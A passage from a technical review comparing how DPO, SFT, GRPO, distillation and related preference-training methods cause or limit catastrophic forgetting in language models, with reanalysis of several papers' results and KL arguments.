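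The KL on the new task's prompts bounds the KL on the old task's prompts only where the two sets overlap. If every old prompt appears in the new data at least a tenth as often as in the old data, the average KL on the old task is at most ten times the average on the new one. If some old prompts never appear, no such bound exists. This is the same coverage problem as before, except that prompts are missing instead of responses.

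A real network uses the same weights for the old and new tasks, which is probably why new-task KL could predict forgetting in *RL's Razor*. But how well it predicts forgetting depends on the tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL only when the two tasks' distributions are close enough.

DPO has this problem because its pairs usually come from the new task. Even if training reached the exact optimum and the KL stayed within R/β on every training prompt, that limit would not apply to old prompts outside the data.

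Adding old prompts would close this gap, but a guarantee would still require a much larger β than usual. With a reward range of 1, the limit R²/(8β²) falls to 0.02 nats only at β = 2.5, 25 times the common value of 0.1.

### KL penalties on the current task

GRPO often includes a reverse KL penalty on the current task's prompts, so removing it shows what it contributes. Luo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025 because a model may have seen older benchmarks during pretraining, which could hide forgetting. BWT in the table is calculated from the two average accuracies.

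| Model size | Method | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% | −27.8 |
| 2 billion | GRPO without KL penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | −14.5 |
| 2 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | −8.1 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| 4 billion | GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| 4 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |

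Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting and makes the model worse at learning new tasks. The BWT scores suggest that this is too harsh, since the penalty reduced forgetting at both model sizes. But with the penalty, the smaller model learned seven points less, so it had less to forget, and its final accuracy was lower. For the larger model, the penalty reduced learning only slightly and raised final accuracy by almost four points. Despite the paper's title, GRPO forgot only about half as much as SFT.

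Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit the old-task KL without storing old data. It penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that the old outputs are most sensitive to these. On the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO had a BWT of −3.0 and the highest final accuracy, at 67.3%. Choosing the protected weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. On the 2-billion-parameter model, CPO again had the highest final accuracy, at 53.8%, but its BWT was much worse, at −14.4, about the same as for GRPO without a KL penalty.

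Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also found only a modest effect. They used GRPO to teach Qwen2-VL-2B 200 image classes in ten stages, with five examples per class. The average drop from each stage's best accuracy was 22.9 points without the standard KL term and 20.0 with it. The results varied by more than four points across class orders, so the term's benefit here is uncertain.

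Yet the same paper has some of the best evidence that drift on the current task matters. Some answers that earned the full reward had drifted much further than others from the previous stage's model. When Lou and colleagues changed GRPO to reward correct answers only if their drift was no more than average, forgetting fell. When they rewarded only the high-drift ones, forgetting rose. They then developed RaPO, which adds a bonus for low drift and steadies the scale of the rewards between stages. RaPO reduced the average drop to 4.7 points, and the bonus alone reduced it to 8.4.

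One possible reason the bonus had a much larger effect than the standard term is that GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. When every answer is correct, a small difference in the bonus becomes the whole training signal. The stages were also similar, with the same kind of question applied to new classes of image, and current-task KL should be most informative when stages are similar.

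Lou and colleagues also tested Li and Hoiem's distillation penalty. Adding it to SFT in the ten-stage experiment reduced forgetting from 39.8 to 26.8 points. It had little effect when the same classes were split into twenty stages (41.9 against 40.4 points), and forgetting was slightly higher with it on a harder image collection. In object detection, it cut forgetting by almost half. So even a penalty that directly matches the old model's outputs can fail to prevent most of the forgetting if it is applied only to new inputs.

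### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT even without a KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to on-policy data. Suppose the old model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.4 to a wrong answer, C. If training uses only the correct answers sampled from the model, A appears five times as often as B. Repeating this leads to probabilities of 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B, at a reverse KL of 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always answers correctly. SFT on a dataset in which every answer is B also leads to perfect accuracy, but at a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

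They prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect policy in this sense. The proof assumes that the policies the model can represent form a particular kind of mathematical family. Those of neural networks generally don't, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reach the same explanation through experiments on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. GRPO preserved old skills about equally well with and without a KL penalty, except when Llama models learned instruction following. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. SFT caused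 much less forgetting when they generated fresh answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, so the data had to be updated as the model changed, but not at every step.

Chen and colleagues didn't test DPO, but their result may apply to it. Even pairs sampled from the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, are on-policy only at the first step. If DPO behaves like SFT in this respect, such pairs would not be enough to limit forgetting, and a developer would have to generate new ones during training.

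They also use a simulation to examine why mode-seeking training, such as reinforcement learning, would preserve old behaviour. Minimising KL(π*‖π_new), as SFT does, should spread probability widely and so keep more of it. SFT did keep more when they modelled the policy as a single bell curve. At the same gain on the new task, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task, SFT pulled probability out of the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost intact. A language model is probably more like the second case, but the simulated SFT data came only from the new task, so nothing in them trained the policy to keep its old peak.

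Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different account. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in a row. Accuracy fell from its best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the final average accuracy (60.0% to 59.5%), but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. They think the penalty mainly stabilises training, and that selective updates are what protect old skills. When all the answers GRPO samples for a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average, so the model doesn't change. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the dataset's answer, even when it already answers correctly or the question is far too hard for it.

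One of Lai and colleagues' own results fits this account poorly. When they filtered out the questions that the model never answered correctly in a few attempts, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have fallen if questions beyond the model's ability caused harmful updates. Their SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, so smaller updates in reinforcement learning could explain part of the original gap.

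The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. When a model samples answers from its own distribution and all of them earn the same reward, the updates towards the different answers cancel on average. This is true even of 1–0 Reinforce, which doesn't compare answers with a group average. The selective updates that Lai and colleagues describe are therefore partly a consequence of on-policy data. Ordinary DPO has neither on-policy data nor this selectivity, because its responses are fixed in advance and a pair whose winner is treated as certain keeps changing the model however well it has learned the preference.

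### When self-distillation forgets more

On-policy data may be necessary for this protection but are not sufficient. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which is unrelated to DPO despite the similar abbreviation. SDPO works like the self-distillation method in the previous section, except that the teacher's prompt contains feedback or a correct solution instead of a demonstration.

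A model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% in mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the original model. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. Another version of SDPO, whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, fell to near zero after the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

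Drift in the teacher may explain the collapse, but the frozen teacher's student also forgot a great deal. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher's training targets. The teacher is given one particular solution, so it may favour that solution's reasoning and formatting even when many other answers would be equally correct. They prove that a student that matches such a teacher moves at least as far from the old model in reverse KL as the closest policy with the same success rate, and usually further.

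In the earlier example, if the teacher has seen a solution like B and gives B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.1, its reverse KL from the old model is 1.82 nats, compared with 0.51 for the closest policy that always answers correctly. The student can still end up at the teacher's distribution even if it writes every training answer itself, because its samples determine only where it gets feedback, while the teacher determines what that feedback is.

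Similarity between tasks did not reliably protect old skills either. After SDPO training on a single subject, the model mostly improved on benchmarks very close to the training data and on those very far from it. It lost the most on tasks in between, which were similar enough to be affected by the training but too different to benefit. For instance, SDPO training on mathematics lowered the score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO lowered it by less than a percentage point.

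## Does DPO forget less than distillation or supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons DPO forgets less than SFT, and sometimes far less. The evidence that it forgets less than distillation comes mainly from one set of experiments, in which the difference was small. In other experiments DPO badly damaged what a model had just learned. Few of these comparisons change only the loss, so the size of DPO's advantage is uncertain even where the results fairly consistently favor it.

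### Five subjects in sequence

Truong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on remote sensing, medicine, autonomous driving, science and finance, in that order. They used the version with a seven-billion-parameter language component and trained it for one epoch per subject with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

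| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA fine-tuning | 65.0% | 53.0% | −14.97 |
| Distillation | 71.4% | 69.2% | −2.71 |
| DPO | 72.8% | 71.7% | −1.33 |
| φ-DPO | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.37 |
| MR-LoRA | 69.6% | 69.6% | −0.01 |

MR-LoRA trains separate LoRA modules and routes each query to one of them, so learning about finance barely changes the weights used for medicine. It forgot the least, but it also learned less than φ-DPO, and its final score was more than four points lower.

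DPO forgot about half as much as distillation. Its final accuracy was 2.5 points higher, of which 1.4 points came from learning the subjects better initially and 1.1 from forgetting less. These differences are small, given that the paper reports single figures with no spread over repeated runs. The paper also doesn't state the weight of the distillation penalty, and a heavier penalty might have made distillation forget as little as DPO.

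Distillation baselines can perform very differently on different benchmarks. On CoIN, another of their benchmarks, the final average over eight tasks was 48.4% for Li and Hoiem's method, 47.3% for plain fine-tuning and 68.9% for φ-DPO. So distillation seems to have prevented very little forgetting on CoIN, although it prevented most of it on the other benchmark.

### What φ-DPO adds

Truong and colleagues designed φ-DPO for unbalanced data. If a science dataset has many biology questions and few on grammar, biology dominates the average gradient. They borrow a remedy from image recognition called focal weighting, which reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right. With p = σ(βu), the probability that the model's implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice, the loss on a pair becomes

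(1 − p)^γ × (−log p)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary DPO. Their preferred value is γ = 2, which multiplies the loss by 0.25 at the start of training, when p = 0.5, and by 0.01 when p reaches 0.9. The gradient shrinks less abruptly. It is 60% of DPO's at the start and 3% of DPO's at p = 0.9, which is a margin of 22 nats for β = 0.1. (The paper prints one term of the gradient with the wrong sign, but software that differentiates the loss automatically would not inherit the mistake.)

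The weighted loss still falls whenever the margin grows, so it sets no upper limit on the KL. But in a run of fixed length, pairs the model has already learned change the model much less. Raising γ from 0 to 2 steadily improved BWT from −1.33 to −0.37, but at γ = 5 BWT fell back to −1.29.

Truong and colleagues also prove that the bias towards large groups disappears as γ grows without limit. This happens only because the gradient from every group disappears too. They acknowledge that a very large γ prevents the model from learning.

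Their other ablations vary β and the weights of the two training losses, φ-DPO and SFT. The final accuracy for β = 0.01 is calculated from the other two columns.

| Setting | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 75.4% | 73.3% | −2.66 |
| β = 0.05 | 75.3% | 73.9% | −1.66 |
| β = 0.1, equal weights (standard) | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.37 |
| β = 0.5 | 72.1% | 71.9% | −0.32 |
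| SFT weight doubled | 75.4% | 73.4% | −2.45 |
| φ-DPO weight doubled | 72.1% | 71.9% | −0.33 |

A larger β reduced forgetting, as expected if β keeps the new model near the old one. But raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 improved BWT by only 0.05 points and reduced new learning by two points. Doubling the weight of the φ-DPO loss had almost exactly the same effect. Early in training, both changes make the preference loss stronger relative to the SFT loss, so we can't tell from the sweep whether β worked by holding the model near its reference or by reducing the relative influence of SFT.

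Doubling the SFT weight moved BWT by about two points, which is more than the whole gap between distillation and DPO.

### The SFT loss in every run

The SFT loss also makes the comparison with plain fine-tuning hard to interpret. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO at first raises the log-probability of the chosen answer with a weight of 0.05, while the SFT loss raises it with a weight of 1. The DPO loss also pushes against the rejected answer, but it doesn't restrain SFT on the chosen one, because both losses raise that answer's log-probability.

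At β = 0.01, the preference loss starts with a weight of at most 0.005, so training should look much like SFT. Yet BWT was −2.66, compared with −14.97 for plain LoRA fine-tuning. DPO and distillation also scored six to eight points higher than plain fine-tuning just after learning each subject. A method that only protects old skills should not raise these scores, unless the old skills helped the model learn the later subjects. The runs probably differ in something besides the loss, although Truong and colleagues report that they followed the benchmark's usual training set-up.

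One known difference is the data. Truong and colleagues had five specialists spend about a month checking and filtering the invented errors that serve as rejected answers. DPO therefore learned from mistakes that an ordinary SFT or distillation run would never use, and none of these mistakes came from a model that had lost an old skill.

Adding noise to the preference data made forgetting worse. BWT fell from −0.37 to −1.02 with 5% noise and to −1.33 with 15%. If the noise consisted of swapped labels, which the paper doesn't specify, it should have reduced forgetting under the KL account, because less lopsided preferences put the best policy closer to the old model. A one-epoch run may stop too early for that closeness to matter.

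A measured KL would help settle such questions, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports one. The experiments support φ-DPO as a way to train on this sequence of subjects, but they don't test whether it forgets less because it stays closer to the old model, which is what the lemmas were meant to prove.

### Seven models in law and medicine

The most informative comparison with SFT comes from *CapTrack*, by Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026). They trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They then measured relative changes in general abilities on 28 existing benchmarks. They define forgetting broadly, to include losses of knowledge and reasoning as well as changes in answer length, refusal rate and use of bullet points.

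In the main experiments, DPO used a fifth of SFT's learning rate and a different amount of data. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which both methods had the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. SFT lowered the scores by an average of 12.7%, and DPO by 2.7%. DPO had lowered them by 2.4% with its original settings, so the lower learning rate and the different data mix explain little of its advantage.

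Changes in style account for some of SFT's poor result. SFT shortened answers by more than a third in the Llama and Gemma families, which might be an advantage in legal work. But DPO also preserved useful abilities better. Reasoning scores for the Llama models fell by 8.2% after legal SFT and 1.2% after DPO. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding fell by 11.3% for Gemma after SFT and hardly changed after DPO. Multilingual ability declined under both methods, by up to 29.4% with SFT and about 9% with DPO. The Qwen models lost little reasoning ability with either.

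DPO might forget less because it learns less, and Thede and colleagues' results on the new skills are mixed. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the average gain in the main experiments was 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with SFT. On a test of whether a medical text describes a cause or only a correlation, SFT did better for all seven models, and DPO made two of them worse than before training. So DPO learned at least as much as SFT in law while forgetting less, but part of its stability in medicine may reflect weaker learning.

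The two datasets in the matched comparison have the same proportion of legal or medical examples, but the SFT answers and the preference pairs come from different collections. This difference could affect the result, because in the experiments on on-policy data, SFT forgot much less when its training answers resembled what the model would have written anyway. A stricter test would run SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs.

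These runs also may not have used pure DPO. Thede and colleagues give the standard DPO formula, but they list an "RPO α" of 0.2 among their settings. In common training software, a setting of that name adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. If they used it that way, the comparison is between SFT alone and DPO mixed with a little SFT.

They also applied DPO after SFT, which restored some of what SFT had damaged. For the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Answer coverage, or how much of the relevant information the answers included, went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Preventing drift can't restore an ability that is already damaged, so the preference data must have taught or re-elicited some of these behaviours.

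In a smaller test on three models, GRPO lost about 4% on average, which Thede and colleagues consider comparable to DPO.

### Preference pairs that rehearse old skills

A developer can also use preference training to make a model practise its old skills directly. A team at Thomson Reuters built models for legal, tax and journalistic work from two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The team first continued pretraining on domain texts and averaged the new weights with the earlier ones to recover lost abilities. It then ran two stages of DPO, followed by reinforcement learning.

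The team left out a separate SFT stage because it found that SFT could quickly damage general abilities, even with a broad dataset that included old material, and that DPO was much more robust. This is useful evidence from people training very large models, but their account of the DPO stage gives no figures for the comparison. The evidence is also not independent of *CapTrack*, since three of that paper's four authors worked on Thomson.

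For each pair, their DPO loss also includes an SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight that depends on the dataset. The weight is large where there is one correct answer or a strict output format, and small or zero where the preference concerns style, helpfulness or refusing harmful requests. The SFT term teaches the format and counters DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less likely along with rejected ones.

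They also divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This stops long responses from dominating the loss, but it changes what β means. For two 100-token responses, a difference of 10 nats in the average log-ratio is a margin of 1,000 nats in ordinary DPO. The limit R/β from the standard derivation therefore no longer applies to the KL for whole responses, and a β of 0.1 constrains the model much less in this loss than in ordinary DPO.

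Some of the first-stage pairs are meant to restore skills that earlier training had weakened, in mathematics, safety, instruction following, science and languages. Several open models answer each question, a judge ranks the answers, and the best one becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the answer from the model being trained if that answer ranked third or lower, and otherwise the second-best answer. These pairs are much closer than φ-DPO's to the kind that would protect old behaviour, because they use questions about old skills and sometimes reject the current model's own mistakes. But they reward the best available answer, which may differ from what the old model would have said.

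After this stage, the model's multilingual scores rose by 9.1% and its reasoning scores by 5.1%, while coding fell by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. These changes are relative to the previous stage, and there was no parallel SFT run for comparison. The data mixture had a large effect even with the same loss function. Chen, Parker and colleagues trained and tested many mixtures, and the best one had a combined score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for proportions chosen by hand.

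Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MetaGDPO*, also combine a preference loss with training data that covers old skills. They chose about 5,000 questions on mathematics, general reasoning and safety, including some from areas that small models already handle well. A larger model wrote ten answers to each question. For each pair of answers ranked next to each other, the smaller model then learned to prefer the better one, with its preference measured relative to a frozen copy of itself.

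On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 79.2% before MetaGDPO training and 80.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning it on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult mathematics problems, lowered the average to 70.6%. The two runs used different questions as well as different losses, so the gap can't be credited to the preference loss alone. Data alone can make a big difference, since adding the safety dataset STAR-1 to LIMO raised the fine-tuned model's average to 77.1%. On DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, fine-tuning on this mixture scored higher than MetaGDPO, at 61.8% against 60.1%.

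The loss in *MetaGDPO* also differs from DPO's in a way that matters for the KL argument. Zhang and colleagues divide each answer's implicit reward by a score for its quality. Because the two answers in a pair have different scores, the term with log Z(x) no longer cancels. They drop it, arguing that it doesn't affect convergence, but the resulting loss no longer has DPO's exact link to a KL-penalised objective. The paper's results are therefore weak evidence about DPO.

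### What the model learned last

Researchers saw early on that DPO damaged skills a model had recently learned. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* compared DPO and IPO with its own method, MPO, in the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier. The table gives Mistral 7B's scores.

| Benchmark | After SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
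| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

MPO adds what the paper calls a KL penalty towards the reference model, but this term is actually an SFT loss on the data from the previous stage. The model therefore keeps training on commonsense and mathematics while it learns preferences. The experiment shows that replaying old data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't test a penalty based on the old model's probabilities.

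DPO had the opposite effect in another experiment in the same paper, where SFT used only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, with no special training on commonsense. DPO on the same preference data then raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%, and the average across all benchmarks from 58.3% to 62.0%. In these two experiments, DPO on HH-RLHF lowered the HellaSwag score only when the model had already been trained for it. One possible explanation is that later training easily disturbs gains from narrow training.

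Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found a more severe version of this problem. They teach a model new facts by continued pretraining (further next-word training on documents), then use preference pairs to help it recall them. The chosen response is the correct answer, and the rejected response is the model's own answer. In one of their experiments, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in length or wording. Ordinary DPO trains the model away from these answers and the knowledge in them.

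Their method, SD-DPO, uses another language model to find these pairs and reverses them. If one-third of the rejected answers are wrong and two-thirds are right, each reversed pair gets a weight of ½. At the start of training, the reversed pairs then push away from the style of the originally chosen answers as strongly as the other pairs push towards it (⅔ × ½ = ⅓ × 1), and the difference in facts remains. A further penalty stops the correct answers in reversed pairs from becoming less likely than under the reference model.

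Their test of general abilities provides almost no evidence about the preference loss, because the two training stages it compares differed so much in other ways. They first continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of text about a collection of stories and articles, which lowered its average score on six standard benchmarks by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. SD-DPO then lowered the score by only another 0.008. But pretraining used ten times the learning rate and nine times as many steps, and only a tenth of its data was replay. Nearly half of the pairs in the SD-DPO stage were general-purpose ones added to prevent forgetting.

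Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this more directly with facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. They used continued pretraining to store 8,819 such changes in three models, then compared ordinary DPO with SD-DPO. The scores below are accuracies on questions about both the old and the new facts.

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | After pretraining | After DPO | After SD-DPO |
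|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

DPO did the most damage when most of the rejected answers were correct, and almost none when most were wrong. In each case, the reference model had just learned the facts, but DPO's dependence on it did not protect them. Yamamoto and Kawahara think preference training mainly affects recall, so the facts may still have been in the weights, but a user would have received the wrong answer either way.

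Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the new material fell by 36 points under ordinary DPO, but its average on the six standard benchmarks rose slightly, from 67.3% to 68.2%, so these general benchmarks did not reveal the loss.

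## Is the protection due to DPO's reward formula or to smaller updates?

Existing experiments can't separate the effect of DPO's reward formula from the effect of smaller updates. The strongest evidence for the reward formula is a comparison in which SFT caused forgetting, while DPO and another loss built on the implicit reward did not. But these two losses also taught the model almost no new mathematics. Other researchers have found that SFT can also preserve nearly all of a model's old skills if the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, is lower.

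### Three losses on the same corrected answers

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that DPO's implicit reward protects old knowledge. They collected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to a set of mathematics questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct each one with as few edits as possible. For example, when asked how many rectangles a 4 × 4 grid of dots can form, Qwen3 counted five lines in each direction and answered 100. The correction keeps Qwen3's headings and most of its wording, but changes the count to four lines and the answer to 36. Lin and Han discarded any correction that changed more than 60% of the answer, and trained on 4,000 of the remaining pairs of wrong and corrected answers.

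These chosen answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, which should reduce the forgetting that off-policy data cause. Lin and Han ran SFT on the corrected answers, and DPO with the corrected answers as chosen and the original ones as rejected. As a control they devised Reward-SFT, which minimises

−log σ(r⁺), where r⁺ = β log[π_new(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)]

Like SFT, this loss uses only the chosen answers, but it scores them by DPO's implicit reward. The paper's own method, SPoT, adds a matching term for the rejected answers, −log σ(−r⁻). A second version of SPoT first subtracts a moving average of the implicit rewards from both r⁺ and r⁻. All runs lasted two epochs, with β = 0.1 wherever the loss contains β.

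The table gives accuracy in per cent. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and the Connect 4 task is to find winning moves in the board game. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | Connect 4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
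| SFT | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| SPoT | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT with moving average | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

The IFEval score fell steadily during SFT but stayed at or slightly above its starting level during DPO and Reward-SFT. Since Reward-SFT never uses a rejected answer, Lin and Han conclude that the decisive factor is the KL constraint in the implicit reward.

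DPO gained only 0.1 points in mathematics and Reward-SFT lost 1.5, while SFT gained 3.7. A model that learns less of the new task may forget less for that reason alone. The DPO and Reward-SFT models did change, since their Connect 4 scores roughly tripled. But a fair comparison with DPO would need an SFT run that also gained about 0.1 points in mathematics. The paper's closest run is SFT on Qwen3's own correct answers, which gained 0.5 points in mathematics but lost 1.5 on IFEval, so a small gain doesn't rule out forgetting.

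Lin and Han blame Reward-SFT's poor result in mathematics on a "pull-up" effect. The corrected and original answers share most of their text, so raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. But this also happened under SFT, which still improved. Reward-SFT may instead have done poorly because its updates became small before it had made enough progress.

SPoT's result is harder to attribute to smaller updates, because it gained more in mathematics than SFT and its IFEval score rose. But its learning rate was 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the 5 × 10⁻⁶ used for SFT. The learning rates also differed by a factor of five on Llama 3.1 8B, where SPoT lost 0.4 points on IFEval and SFT lost 5.0. Lin and Han say they tuned the baselines systematically, but they don't give the learning rates for DPO and Reward-SFT. The code page, Visual-AI's *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), lists only the settings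 for SPoT. If DPO and Reward-SFT also ran at 10⁻⁶, they differed from SFT in learning rate as well as loss.

### What the shrinking weight does

The gradient of Reward-SFT on each answer is the SFT gradient multiplied by β[1 − σ(r⁺)]. For a single example, the two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. This means the reward formula and smaller updates overlap as explanations, because the formula in Reward-SFT only changes how much each example contributes, and when. It is still unclear whether this reweighting does anything that a lower learning rate wouldn't.

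Lin and Han call the factor 1 − σ(r⁺) an "elastic tether". It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. When the implicit reward r⁺ reaches 10, the factor is about 0.000045, so training on that example has practically stopped. They compare this to early stopping applied to each example separately.

Their calculation sets β to 1, but they trained with β = 0.1. At that value, a reward of 10 means the answer's log-probability has risen by 100 nats.

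| Change in log-probability (nats) | Implicit reward | 1 − σ(reward) | Full weight, including β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

After a rise of 20 nats, the answer is about 485 million times as likely as before, and the weight is still almost a quarter of its starting value. But if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, that rise makes each token only 2% more likely on average. At 50 nats, when the weight has nearly vanished, each token is about 5% more likely. The weight can therefore substantially slow further updates on long mathematical solutions.

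It hardly works for short answers. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.1, its log-probability can rise by at most 2.3 nats, and the factor falls only from 0.50 to 0.44. DPO's brake depends on the margin, which can still grow as the rejected answer becomes less likely, but the brake then takes effect only after that answer's probability has fallen a lot. This matters for φ-DPO's benchmarks, where many of the image questions have answers of a few words.

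SFT also slows down during training, although Lin and Han write that it keeps pushing at full strength even when an answer's probability is already about 0.99. SFT's coefficient does stay at 1, but the gradient it multiplies shrinks. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, SFT's gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. SFT therefore slows down as the tokens become nearly certain, while Reward-SFT slows down once the whole answer's probability has risen enough from its starting value. If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens starts with a probability of 0.9, SFT can raise the answer's log-probability by up to 105 nats, and Reward-SFT will have almost stopped by half that increase.

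The training curves fit this account. The implicit reward of the chosen answers levelled off under Reward-SFT and kept rising under SFT. But the losses of both Reward-SFT and DPO fell quickly to near zero, which requires a large change in the model. For Reward-SFT at β = 0.1 to reach an average loss of 0.01, the log-probability of the chosen answers must have risen by at least 46 nats on average.

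"Tether" is also a misleading name, because nothing pulls the model back. The weight becomes small but never negative, so an answer that has already gained 50 nats still gets a slight push in the same direction. The closest thing to a pull is in the first row of the table, where a chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Its weight then rises above 0.5, and training pushes its probability up again. This protects only the answers in the training data. If learning mathematics disturbs how the model follows word-count instructions, the implicit rewards in the loss can stay the same. A distillation penalty on instruction-following prompts would respond to that change directly.

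Comparing the two versions of SPoT gives a rough test of whether forgetting is limited because chosen answers stop contributing to training. One version subtracts the moving average, which keeps training on answers that would otherwise have stopped contributing. Lin and Han say this takes the model further from the reference in KL. That version scored one point lower on IFEval and 2.7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, as their account predicts. But one point on IFEval is only about five of its 541 prompts, and both versions still scored higher than the original model, so subtracting the average did not bring back the forgetting seen with SFT.

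DPO has another advantage on these data. The two answers in a pair often begin with identical text, and those tokens add the same log-probability to both sides of the margin, so they cancel. In the rectangle example, DPO has no gradient on anything before the first correction, whereas SFT trains on the entire answer. Changing the shared text less could reduce damage elsewhere. But Reward-SFT also trains on the entire answer, and its IFEval score did not fall, so this cancellation can't be the only protection.

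Lin and Han also tested DPO with an added SFT loss, and the IFEval score fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. The added loss keeps training the model toward the chosen answer after the DPO weight has become small. However, every φ-DPO run also included an SFT loss, and forgetting was still close to zero. The shrinking weight that comes from DPO's reward formula was therefore probably not the only thing that kept forgetting low in those runs.

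### When β acts like a learning rate

At the first step, DPO and Reward-SFT raise the chosen answer's probability with a gradient weight of β/2, which is a twentieth of SFT's when β = 0.1. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so dividing the gradient by 20 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 20. DPO could therefore forget less simply because its updates are smaller.

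Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured this effect by training Qwen3-4B with SGD on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, at a fixed learning rate, with β ranging from 0.0005 to 0.01. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. At very small β, the model stayed close to the reference model, although β is usually read as a penalty for moving away from the reference, so the smallest values would be expected to give the largest KL. The KL was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 nats per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

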